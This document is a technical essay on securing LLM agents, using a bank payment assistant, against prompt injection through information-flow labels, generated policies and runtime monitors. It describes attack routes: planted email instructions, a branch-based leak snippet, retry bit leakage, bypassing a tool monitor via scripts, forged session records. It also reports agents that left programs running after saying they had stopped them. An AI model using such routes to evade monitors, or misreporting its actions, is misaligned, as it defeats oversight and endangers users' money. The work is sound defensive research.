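FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the four applications, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with the same checks and 84% for the agent without checks. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, mostly because o1 handled the variables better. Later models may do even better.

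Costa and colleagues reported zero successful attacks against FIDES after inspecting and discounting three that AgentDojo had counted, for example because the policy allowed the message in question. They also marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a bank would not know in advance which fields an attacker will choose.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and got a less favourable result. They compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, their own programming language with built-in labels.

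| Agent | Banking tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Banking tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, label checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

With its policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished. Randori stopped all but two in 1,296 runs across three models. Randori's apparent improvement over CaMeL is uncertain because there are only 16 banking tasks, so each percentage has a margin of error of around 20 points. Randori also implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and looser rules may account for part of the improvement.

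Most of the protection in this test came from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Even with its policies off, CaMeL let only 5 attacks succeed in 622 completed runs. Turning the policies on thus cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half while stopping very few attacks. The policies would probably matter more against an attacker who knew the design, since AgentDojo's attacks are older than CaMeL and do not specifically target the values that a fixed plan passes along.

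### Leaks through branches and retries

Labels are easy to get wrong when a program has branches. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter missed a leak that researchers had known about since the 1970s. A version of it looks like this:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > 10000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("thief", "rich")
```

If the balance is 20,000, the third line sets tmp to False and marks it as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so rich stays True and keeps its public label, and the interpreter allows the email. If the balance is 5,000, the fourth line sets rich to False and no email goes out. The thief learns whether the balance is above 10,000, although no secret value was copied into a public variable. An attacker would find it hard to get such a program into the plan when the planner reads no untrusted text, but the labels are supposed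 to hold for any plan.

Two other gaps were simpler. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer text produced text that counted as trusted, which would defeat R3 if the program built the payee's details that way. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop that its labels do not cover. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret by whether the policy blocks it, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

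*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a language that has only bounded loops and simple conditions. Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for every program in LLMbda, including programs that a model writes during the session. The proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent. It assumes that the developer has labelled each data source correctly and put a check in front of each sensitive tool. To avoid the retry problem, Randori tests its program on an artificial bank account until it works, and only then runs it on the real one.

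FIDES is designed to provide a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, which covers the direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant replies to the plumber only when the account has enough money in it, any reply reveals that the balance is high enough. Costa and colleagues defend the weaker guarantee as practical, because full noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. The guarantee also excludes side channels such as the timing of calls.

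### Who may lower a label?

Some tasks require an exception. If a customer says "pay the bill in this file", the payee has to come from the file, so somebody must be able to declare an untrusted value trusted. This is called endorsement, and the equivalent for secrets is declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort such exceptions by what a system releases, who releases it, where in the system and when. They warn against specifying only one of these. A shop may be allowed to log four digits of a credit card number, but if an attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number. Yes-or-no answers in FIDES can be combined in the same way, and 34 of them are enough to specify any ten-digit account number.

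In Randori, the planner itself decides on endorsements and writes them into its program before reading anything untrusted, so a planted instruction cannot add one. When Garby and colleagues removed the planner's ability to endorse, the share of tasks completed fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

Both successful attacks on Randori exploited an endorsement. The user had asked it to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues reply that no label can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file, and CaMeL's developers excluded the same case from their threat model. The reply is fair about what labels can do, but this is exactly the kind of fraud a bank worries about. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot cause secrets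 to leak, but they concede that nothing stops an overly permissive planner from endorsing any data.

A bank would do better not to let the model decide. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a release that works once, for one exact payload and one recipient. The bank could ask the customer to approve a specific account and amount on its own screen and endorse only that payment, although customers may not check the digits closely.

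*Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to agents that type commands into a computer, discusses a rule for secrets that needs fewer approvals. The agent may send data if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. Under this rule, the assistant can send a bank statement to a new accountant if the customer asks it to, but not if the instruction came from an email.

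### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of calls and a final answer solve it whatever the data are. Paying the plumber's invoice is data-independent if the amount can stay in a variable. The request "If one of my emails asks for a meeting, put it in the calendar" is data-dependent because the right actions depend on what the emails say. The researchers count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and 43.8% of its banking tasks as data-dependent.

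A yes-or-no question is enough for the meeting, but not for "read this file and do what it says", where the answer could be almost anything. CaMeL's planner worked around this by writing a program with a branch for each tool, so that the file's text selected the actions. With the policies off, this let an attack through, even though the planner had never read the file.

An agent can sometimes complete a task without reading the data hidden from it. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must change the password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The FIDES planner couldn't see the payment references, but it saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted the task as completed, and the planner broke no rule, but a customer might not want decisions made on so little information.

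The designers mostly accept that their systems will prevent some tasks from being completed. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper by 11 researchers who recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and who consider this a good trade-off. In TypeGuard, a similar system, the number of completed Slack tasks fell from 15 of 21 to 8 when the policies were switched on. Garby and colleagues observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggested asking the user.

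### Attacks that break no rule

An attacker can also do harm without changing where any data goes. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. A customer who asks whether any bills are overdue could get a false "no" in the same way. The answer has the right form and goes to the right person, so the monitor does not block it.

The same trick can change the amount of a payment. If the email makes the quarantined model return a total of 480 instead of 180, the plumber receives 300 too much, and R1, R2 and R3 all allow the payment. Costa and colleagues reply that a stricter policy can require every argument to be trusted. The customer would then have to type in the amount, because the assistant could no longer take it from an emailed invoice.

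A value with a trusted label can still be wrong. For example, if a customer has paid two plumbers, the planner may pick the wrong one even with no attacker involved. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can damage the integrity of its data by computing it incorrectly, and that ruling this out would require proving the program correct.

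## How can we know that the formal rules say what people meant?

A monitor can be proven to enforce its rules even if those rules don't express what the bank or its customer wanted. People state permissions in ordinary language, and these must be translated into formal rules before a monitor can apply them. The newest language models translate short, precise descriptions well, but a vague permission has no single correct translation.

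### One sentence, three rules

Suppose a customer tells the bank, "The assistant may pay my usual bills." A developer could turn this sentence into any of three rules. Let p be the payee and a the amount.

- **Past payee.** The customer has paid the account before: allow(p, a) ↔ paid(p).
- **Regular payment.** The customer has paid the account in each of the last three months, and the amount is no higher than the largest of those payments: allow(p, a) ↔ paid₁(p) ∧ paid₂(p) ∧ paid₃(p) ∧ a ≤ max(p).
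- **Household biller.** The account is on the bank's list of household billers, and the customer has not paid it yet this month: allow(p, a) ↔ biller(p) ∧ ¬paid₀(p).

The customer's electricity bill has been between 80 and 90 for months, and he has paid the plumber once.

| Transfer | Past payee | Regular payment | Household biller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 to the electricity company | allow | allow | allow |
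| 140 to the electricity company after a cold month | allow | block | allow |
| 180 to the plumber | allow | block | block |
| 85 to a new electricity company | block | block | allow |

All three rules are exact, and the bank could prove a monitor correct for any of them. Each also has a weakness the customer might not expect. The past-payee rule lets the assistant pay a man who once sold the customer a bicycle, the regular-payment rule blocks a heating bill that rises in cold weather, and the household-biller rule puts no limit on the amount.

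### How well language models translate

Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck. Their review cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language were semantically correct. Those figures are out of date, but Dantas and colleagues rightly warn that verifying a wrong translation gives false assurance.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. The tasks involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A program turns each translation and the correct answer into graphs of objects and facts, fills in every fact that the goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match. Translations that state the same problem in different ways therefore count as correct.

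Zuo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for the largest Gemma 2 model after extra training on the task. Many errors had little to do with meaning. The models kept adding types to objects even though the definitions they were given did not use types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

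*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on samples of 60 Planetarium problems. The translating model could revise each translation up to twice, using feedback from automatic checks and a second language model.

| Model | Correct, no worked example | Correct, one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
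| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the models themselves. Even before any revision, Opus 4.7 was right in at least 96.7% of cases.

These scores are weaker evidence about permissions than they appear. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that much of their test material is already close to the formal version, whereas "usual bills" is not. On problems that involve time and quantities, as the regular-payment rule does, GPT-5.5 reproduced the reference answer in at most 13.3% of cases and Opus 4.7 in at most 25.0%, although nearly all their translations passed the automatic checks. The comparison was strict, so many of the mismatches may be harmless, but nobody has established how many.

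*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested models on less tidy language. Employees of a software company, most of whom did not know PDDL, wrote 90 goals, half of which could not be expressed with the definitions provided. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Their most common error was to produce a formal goal for a request that the definitions could not express. This kind of error is more worrying for a bank, because if its policy language has no term for "usual", a model may substitute a term with a similar meaning, and the resulting rule will look like any other.

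The closest test to the bank's problem is *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), in which open-weight models turned written policies into access rules. It reports that 95.7% of the rules were faithful to their source sentences. That is good for a draft, but if errors are independent, the chance that every rule in a 20-rule policy is faithful is only 0.957²⁰, or about 42%.

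### A policy with a proof

Three systems go further and generate the policy that a monitor then enforces. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a security request in ordinary language and a description of the agent:

1. A language model writes a Python function that will allow or deny actions. It also writes constraints, which state what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards.
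2. The model looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. It might ask whether a single earlier payment makes a bill "usual". If no user is available, the model chooses the most plausible reading itself.
3. The model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them or the attempts run out.
4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove {C_pre} f {C_post}. This means that if the preconditions hold when function f starts, the postconditions hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.
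5. When the agent proposes an action, a language model extracts the facts that the function needs from the agent's inputs and outputs. The function then gives the verdict.

Only Nagini, the test runs and the finished function are deterministic. The proof compares a function with constraints that a language model derived from the same request, so it cannot detect a misreading that affects both. If the model takes "usual" to mean "paid before", Nagini will prove the past-payee function correct. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the verification's soundness depends on the user checking the constraints by hand. Step 5 has the same weakness as ActGov, because the verdict depends on facts that a language model records.

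VeriGuard stopped every attack on the ASB benchmark with all four models tested. A much simpler defence, in which a language model judged directly whether each action complied with the policy, did too. But agents finished more of their tasks with VeriGuard. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they finished 63.3%, against 40.2% with the simpler defence. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof. The proof may still prevent errors that ASB's attacks don't trigger, but these results don't measure its benefit.

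The success rate of attacks also depended on how VeriGuard responded to a violation. It was 11.9% when VeriGuard only sent the agent the broken rule and a request for a new plan, and 0% when it also blocked the tool call that broke the rule.

VeriGuard made no mistakes on EICU-AC, a test in which each hospital role may read only certain databases. These rules name the roles and the data explicitly, so they leave much less to interpret than a phrase like "usual bills".

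### A permission form and a growing graph

FAVA has a language model fill in a form instead of writing code. The form has five fields: the intent of the task, the assets involved, the actions, any obligations (such as a review that must come first) and the sinks, where data may end up. Each entry links to the words or events that support it. Ordinary code then turns the form into a graph whose edges show how data and conditions connect the steps. An SMT solver checks the graph against a fixed policy, and a gateway blocks any action that would break the policy.

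The graph grows as the agent works. Suppose the assistant reads the customer's transaction history and then tries to email someone outside the bank. Reading the history adds a node labelled "private", and everything derived from it inherits the label. The solver must authorise the email on the enlarged graph, so it can now refuse an email it would have allowed before. New data and labels can never turn a refusal into permission. That takes an explicit event, such as the completion of an obligation or a trusted program removing the private details.

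The language model still has some influence over the verdict, because FAVA blocks an action if the form marks the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous, even when the solver finds no violation.

The 90.5% accuracy that *FAVA* reports on 801 cases is misleading. Two of its four test sets, OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, describe tasks in ordinary language. They contain 72 cases that FAVA should have allowed, and it allowed three. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 92.6% on OctoBench, where FAVA scored 90.8%, and would have matched FAVA's 84.4% on OpenAgentSafety. FAVA decided all 225 cases in the other two test sets correctly, but in 190 of them the benchmark supplied evidence that FAVA attached directly to the offending steps.

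Most of the errors came from the form. In one case the user wanted an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse. In another, the model missed a project's rules about testing, so the solver had no rule to enforce and allowed the action.

### Conditions for each planned step

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives a plan from the user's instruction and checks the agent against it. One language model call writes the goal in Prolog, a logic programming language. Another breaks the goal into tool calls, each with a precondition and a postcondition, and lists dangerous patterns such as a command that deletes everything. The Prolog interpreter checks the syntax of both outputs.

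From then on, the monitor uses Prolog to decide on each action the agent proposes. It checks for dangerous patterns and checks whether earlier approved steps have established the action's precondition. It can approve the action, prompt the user to confirm it, send it back for revision or reject it.

Their own example shows how meaning can get lost on the way. The instruction is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The formal goal still contains the 1,000, but the plan reduces the condition to this:

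```
check_balance:   precondition true,           postcondition balance_known
transfer_money:  precondition balance_known,  postcondition transfer_complete
```

The Prolog is valid and the check works as designed, but the monitor requires the agent to look up the balance before the transfer without comparing it with 1,000. A customer with 600 in the account would have to notice the problem when the confirmation request appears.

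Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of tasks with safety failures fell from 77% to 39% overall and from 74% to 47% in finance. Helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 1.0 to 1.9. Part of the gain may come from better planning, because a stronger model (o1) wrote the plans for agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor rejected 292 of 1,081 proposed actions, and in 68% of these cases the agent found an acceptable alternative within three attempts. When it did not, RefineAct could let the last proposed action go ahead, unless the agent was trying to declare the task finished. A bank would have to change that, because the rules aren't enforced if a rejected action can still go ahead.

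The three systems divide the work as follows:

| System | What a language model decides | What a deterministic program decides |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard | The policy code, the constraints, the tests and the facts about each action; also the meaning of unclear words if no user answers | Whether the code meets the constraints, and the verdict on the recorded facts |
| FAVA | The entries in the permission form, including how risky the task is | The graph, the solver's check and the block |
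| RefineAct | The goal, the planned steps, their conditions and the dangerous patterns | Whether the syntax is valid, whether earlier steps established a precondition, and whether a pattern matches |

In all three, a language model makes the step from ordinary to formal language, and the deterministic part inherits its mistakes.

### Ways to check a translation

The bank can ask the customer about cases where the possible rules disagree. Given the formula Past ∧ ¬Regular, a solver searches for a transfer that the past-payee rule allows and the regular-payment rule blocks, such as the cold month's electricity bill of 140. The customer can say whether the assistant should pay it without reading any logic. For the three rules above, two questions are enough. If the customer wants the assistant to pay the plumber, only the past-payee rule fits. If not, the customer's answer about the electricity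 bill decides between the other two. This works only if one of the candidate rules is right, and the customer may have meant a rule that nobody wrote down. Dantas and colleagues report that systems that ask users to clarify their requirements make fewer errors, but some errors persist when requirements are new or ambiguous.

Another method is to test the policy on cases with known answers. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a generated policy as correct only if it compiles, satisfies a style checker and passes both positive and negative tests. For a bank, positive tests would be payments that the policy must allow, and negative tests would be payments that it must block. The bank could take many positive cases from the customer's past payments, but it would have to invent most of the negative ones because few past payments are thefts.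 People should supply the answers, because a model that writes both the policy and the tests, as in VeriGuard, may misread the request in the same way twice.

A program can also translate each formal rule back into English for comparison with the original. The study of access rules did this, with a separate language model call to judge whether the source sentence states the rule. It also ran five simple checks, without a language model, for errors that this step could not detect. Together, the judge and the checks caught 26 of the 31 errors and sent only 10.5% of sentences to a person. Language models are not always such good judges, though. When Rosa and colleagues examined 24 of their translations by hand, they agreed with their language model critic on only 13; the critic had rejected eight faithful translations and accepted three unfaithful ones. The critic in their main experiments was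 GPT-4.1-mini, so a newer model might do better.

Back-translation is also weakest when the original is vague. "The assistant may pay any account the customer has paid before" accurately paraphrases the past-payee rule, but only the customer knows whether that is what he means by his usual bills.

Finally, an expert can approve the policy before anyone uses it. Oracle describes a design like this for business software. A language model drafts a rule from an agreed vocabulary, a validator checks its form, and an analysis tool looks for conflicts, missing cases and counterexamples. The policy's author then reviews and approves it, after which a deterministic engine makes every decision. This is a concept from a vendor's blog, with no test results, but it sensibly uses the language model where a person can still correct it. Experts overlook things, so approval works best when the reviewer sees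 concrete cases along with the rule.

### Standing rules or rules for each task?

This checking takes time, so it suits standing rules that experts write once. A bank can review R1 to R3, test them on a year of payments and use them for every customer. The rules are written before the agent reads any email, so no attacker can influence their wording.

The argument for generating rules is least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. If the customer asks the assistant to pay the plumber 180, the assistant needs permission for only that payment. R1 to R3 would also allow a payment of 450 to the electricity company, and no expert can write a new policy for every request. Batole and colleagues add that hand-written rules demand expertise and do not adapt to new tasks.

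*FAVA* supports the case against static permissions with a study of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. In 90% of the projects, these files contain rules about order, such as running the tests before saving a change, and over 40% contain nested conditions. This is good evidence against plain lists of permitted tools, but weaker evidence for generating rules task by task, because the files consist of standing rules, and a temporal logic can express many of them.

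Generated rules are also hard to review. A customer who has to approve a new policy for each request will develop consent fatigue, but if nobody approves the policies, the bank has to trust that the translation is correct.

A bank can get most of both benefits by letting generated rules only narrow the standing ones:

allowed = standing rules ∩ rules for this task.

A mistranslation can then block a legitimate payment or fail to narrow the permissions, but it cannot allow anything that R1 to R3 forbid. It can still cause limited damage. For example, under the past-payee reading, the assistant could send the bicycle seller 450 without asking.

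This arrangement does not cover permissions meant to allow more than the standing rules do. If the customer's rent is 900 and he wants the assistant to pay it every month without asking, "my usual bills" becomes an exception to R1, and a wrong translation could let other large payments through. The bank should show the customer a few payments that such an exception would allow and a few that it would block, and have him approve the exception before it takes effect.

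## What would have to be proved for an execution boundary to hold?

An execution boundary holds if the agent carries out only actions that the policy allows, whatever text the model produces. This property follows from six premises about the policy, the monitor and the software around them, none of which concerns the model. The proof is short, but the premises are hard to establish for a real system.

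### The theorem and its proof

Let σ be the trace of what has actually happened so far, and P the set of traces that the policy permits. The monitor can block actions such as a transfer, but can only observe other events, such as an incoming message. The theorem is that if the following premises hold throughout a session, then σ ∈ P at every moment, whatever the model outputs.

- **Enforceable policy.** P is a safety property, the empty trace belongs to P, and an event that the monitor can only observe never takes a trace out of P.
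- **Complete mediation.** Every action with an outside effect waits for the monitor and happens only if the monitor allows it.
- **True description.** The monitor's description d of the pending action a matches what the tool will do: d = a.
- **Authentic history.** The record h that the monitor reads matches what has happened: h = σ.
- **Correct verdict.** The monitor allows d only if h·d ∈ P.
- **No relevant change.** Nothing that happens between the check and the execution affects whether P permits the action.

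The description and the history only have to be right about the details the policy mentions. R1, for instance, doesn't depend on the payment reference, so an error there does no harm.

The proof is by induction on the length of the trace:

1. At the start the trace is empty, and the empty trace is in P.
2. Suppose the trace σ is in P after n events. If the monitor can only observe the next event, the longer trace is also in P, because the policy is enforceable.
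3. If the next event is an action a, the monitor must have allowed it. Its verdict was correct, so h·d ∈ P. Since h = σ and d = a, this means that σ·a ∈ P. Nothing relevant has changed since the check, so P still permits a when it takes effect.
4. The trace is therefore in P after every event. This also covers sessions that never end. If an endless session broke a safety property, some finite beginning of it would already be outside P, and there is no such beginning.

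To prove that the monitor never blocks a compliant action, the bank also needs the converse of "correct verdict", namely that the monitor allows d whenever h·d ∈ P.

Palumbo and colleagues state a similar guarantee for FORGE, their Datalog monitor, under two conditions. The monitor must intercept every relevant action before its effect occurs, and the facts it receives must faithfully describe the relevant events, dependencies and identities. They exclude policies that authorise the agent to tamper with the monitor or the policy. The theorem requires the same exclusion, because an agent that can rewrite the monitor can make the premises false during a session.

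### What goes wrong without each premise

| Missing premise | Where the proof breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable policy | An event that nobody could block takes the trace out of P | The policy forbids overdrafts, and a direct debit causes one |
| Complete mediation | An action enters the trace without a verdict | The assistant runs a script that contacts the payment server directly |
| True description | The monitor judged d, but a happened | The tool has a "repeat monthly" option that the monitor ignores, so the customer pays 400 every month |
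| Authentic history | h·d is in P, but σ·d is not | A line planted in an email makes the thief's account look like the result of a lookup |
| Correct verdict | The monitor allows d although h·d is outside P | The code drops leading zeros, so it confuses account 0123 with account 123 |
| No relevant change | P permitted a at the check but not at the execution | The policy caps a session's transfers at 1,000, and the assistant submits two of 600 at once. Each check finds a total of zero |

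Some rules don't need all six premises. R2 allows payments only to accounts that an earlier lookup returned, and the set of those accounts can only grow during a session. A payment that R2 permits at the check is therefore still permitted when it executes. The cap on total transfers lacks this property, so the bank would have to make each transfer wait until the previous one is complete.

Even with all six premises, the theorem covers only the policy as written, which may not express what the customer meant.

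### Is the monitor's code correct?

The evidence is strongest for this premise. VeriMon, a monitor for the temporal logic MFOTL, has a correctness proof whose every step was checked by a program, the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Joshua Schneider, Basin and colleagues, describes how they built it. (The theory of security automata is by a different Schneider, Fred.)

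Schneider and colleagues also use induction. They start from a definition of what each formula means on a trace and from an invariant, a statement about the monitor's memory that should always be true. For R2, the invariant would be that the stored set contains exactly the accounts that lookups have returned so far. They prove that the invariant holds when the monitor starts and that each new event preserves it. It follows that the monitor reports exactly the violations that the definition requires.

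The verdict on a rule that refers only to the past, such as R2, comes at the same step as the call, early enough to block it. A rule about the future, such as "a receipt follows within ten minutes", may get a verdict only after more events.

VeriMon's definitions and proofs took about 3,000 lines, which the researchers call a modest effort. Isabelle then generated the program from them. The parsers that read the formulas and the log are unverified, as are about 130 lines of code that connect them to the verified part. If a parser misread an account number, VeriMon would correctly apply the formula to the wrong account. VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly, the unverified monitor it is based on. An agent makes far fewer calls than either can handle. Random tests against VeriMon also revealed unusual cases in which MonPoly and DejaVu, another established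 monitor, did not follow the standard meaning of the logic.

A later version can also count events and add up amounts, which is necessary to enforce a cap on total transfers. Its entry in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues, 2020), records an October 2021 correction to how it calculated medians. The definition of the median was presumably wrong, since the proof only shows that the program matches its definitions.

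Cedar is the policy language in Amazon's gateway for agents. Its developers wrote a simple model of the policy engine in Lean, another proof assistant, and a faster version in the programming language Rust for actual use. *How We Built Cedar* lists seven properties that they proved about the model. Four of them concern how the engine combines permit and forbid rules, and another is that every evaluation finishes.

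These proofs don't cover the Rust code. The developers test it by generating random policies and requests and comparing its answers with the model's. By April 2026 they were running about 100 million such tests every night, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*. They release a new version only if its model, proofs and tests are up to date. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, which checks policies for errors. Tests of the Rust code uncovered 21 more in various components, six of them by comparing its decisions with the model's. The model doesn't include the parser, which turns a written policy into data.

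So Cedar's verdicts are proved correct for the model and very thoroughly tested for the code that runs. That should be enough for most purposes, but random tests can miss a rare input that an attacker finds by deliberate search. In 2024, the developers judged that tools for proving Rust code directly were not ready, but the tools have improved since then. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs about production Rust code, which a program first translates into Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports similar work. Both projects concern cryptography, so they don't show that the method would work for all of Cedar's Rust code, which had roughly 16,000 lines in 2024.

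Cedar's static analysis, which translates rules into logical formulas for a solver, now has machine-checked proofs too. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proves in Lean that this translation misses no counterexamples and produces no false ones, provided the SMT solver is correct. The proofs took 505 hours of work. Building on them, Torlak modelled and verified five kinds of analysis in one day. The production version is also written in Rust here, and the developers test it against the Lean version.

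### Does every action pass through the monitor?

A monitor that checks tool calls often can't tell what a call will cause. Suppose a coding agent must run the tests before it commits a change (saves it to the project's history). The agent writes a script containing the commit command, then runs it. The monitor receives only a call to run a script, which the policy allows, so the commit happens without a check that the tests were run.

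*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules inside the operating system. Its checks run in the kernel, the core of Linux, which every program must go through to open a file, start another program or use the network. ActPlane labels programs, files and connections, and passes the labels on as data moves. If a program reads a password file and then tries to contact an outside server, a rule can block the connection, no matter how many scripts lie between the agent and that program.

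The ActPlane evaluation used 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and 190 short sessions written by a language model. In 114 of the sessions, the agent broke a rule directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of these violations. Three tool-level methods, including the label system FIDES, detected between 34% and 40% and missed nearly all of those hidden in harmless-looking files.

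Most of ActPlane's misses came from faulty rules, which a language model had written. After the model revised the rules using the missed cases, detection rose to 94.7%, though the researchers measured this on the same cases. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 sessions that broke no rule, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that ActPlane checks every event that reaches one of its hooks, the points in the kernel where it is attached. A rule against running the program "git" does not stop an agent that writes its own version of git, although the new program's file changes and connections remain visible. In a separate safety test, some agents did harm by changing a database inside another service, where ActPlane had no hook. ActPlane can block an operation before it happens or kill the program afterwards, but only blocking satisfies the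 theorem. Killing the program after a bank transfer would be too late to prevent the transfer.

The operating system can detect every connection but often can't interpret it, which is the opposite of the tool layer's weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a web browser. The operating system can restrict which files the browser writes, but only the browser can decide which cookies to send to which site. In the bank's case, the kernel can detect an encrypted connection to the payment server but can't read the payee or the amount. The bank needs a monitor that can read the payment, and a separate mechanism that forces all payments through that monitor.

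For payments, the simplest solution is to keep the payment server's password away from the agent. FORGE can add the password to a web request after the monitor has allowed the request. If the agent's script contacts the server directly, the server rejects the request because it lacks the password. Complete mediation then depends on keeping the password secret and on the bank's own server, which the bank can inspect. Complete mediation is much harder to achieve for an agent with general access to a computer, because no single server handles all its actions.

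Current products fall short of this standard. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three widely available command-line agents. It found boundaries that one tool enforced but another did not, and programs that kept running after the agent reported stopping them.

ActPlane also has to trust the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code and no proof of correctness. A much smaller kernel, seL4, has such a proof. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that researchers proved in Isabelle/HOL that about 10,000 lines of C do what their specification says, and later extended the proofs to the compiled program, access control and information flow. A bank could run the agent in a compartment on seL4 whose only connection leads to the monitor. The proofs would then rule out any other way through the kernel, provided the bank configured the compartment correctly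 and the hardware worked as assumed. The agent's usual tools expect Linux, so the compartment would need a copy of Linux inside it. A flaw in that copy would let the agent take over its own compartment but not leave it.

### Do the monitor's facts match what happens?

"True description" is largely unproved. For send_money(p, a), the bank would have to prove that the call moves the amount a from the customer's account to p and changes nothing else that the policy mentions. Proving that nothing else changes is difficult because the proof has to cover fees, currency conversion, standing orders and whatever else the payment software can do. FORGE's policies rely on the declared meaning of each fact, but nothing in FORGE checks that a tool's actions match that meaning.

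Such proofs are feasible for narrow tools, but they have to cover every way of using the tool. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a system that takes its specifications from existing tests, so it proves the code correct only for the order of calls in each test. Its proof might cover a transfer in a fresh session but not one that follows a cancelled transfer. *Pre-QED* aims to build specifications that cover all legal uses.

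Testers can also measure effects directly. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) uses receipts from a local web server and digital fingerprints of protected files to check what happened after a tool call. A bank could do the same with its ledger. Such tests can reveal a false description but can't prove that none remain. A tool that runs any command has no short description, which is a good reason not to give such a tool to an assistant that handles payments.

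Forged records, like planted account numbers, can undermine "authentic history". *Ring-0 by Default* also found that an agent resuming an earlier session trusted a forged record of it. An attacker who could edit the bank's record could add a lookup that never happened. The monitor should therefore keep its own record, which the agent cannot change. *Ring-0 by Default* lists an audit log that the agent cannot write to as a problem that still needs work.

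The last premise, that nothing relevant changes before execution, requires care when several things happen at once. FORGE waits to decide until its graph contains every event that the pending action depends on. This protects R2, because the graph will include the lookup. Waiting would not protect the cap of 1,000 if two agents made payments in parallel, because neither payment depends on the other. The bank could enforce the cap in its ledger by checking the total and making the transfer as one indivisible step.

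Timing errors occur in real harnesses. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model write a formal version of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which parallel steps finish. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove the remaining code correct.

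### When one agent hands work to another

If the assistant can start helper agents, the boundary has to hold for them too. Let A(g) be the set of calls that agent g may make. The usual requirement is

A(helper) ⊆ A(parent)

at each handover, so permissions shrink or stay the same however long the chain.

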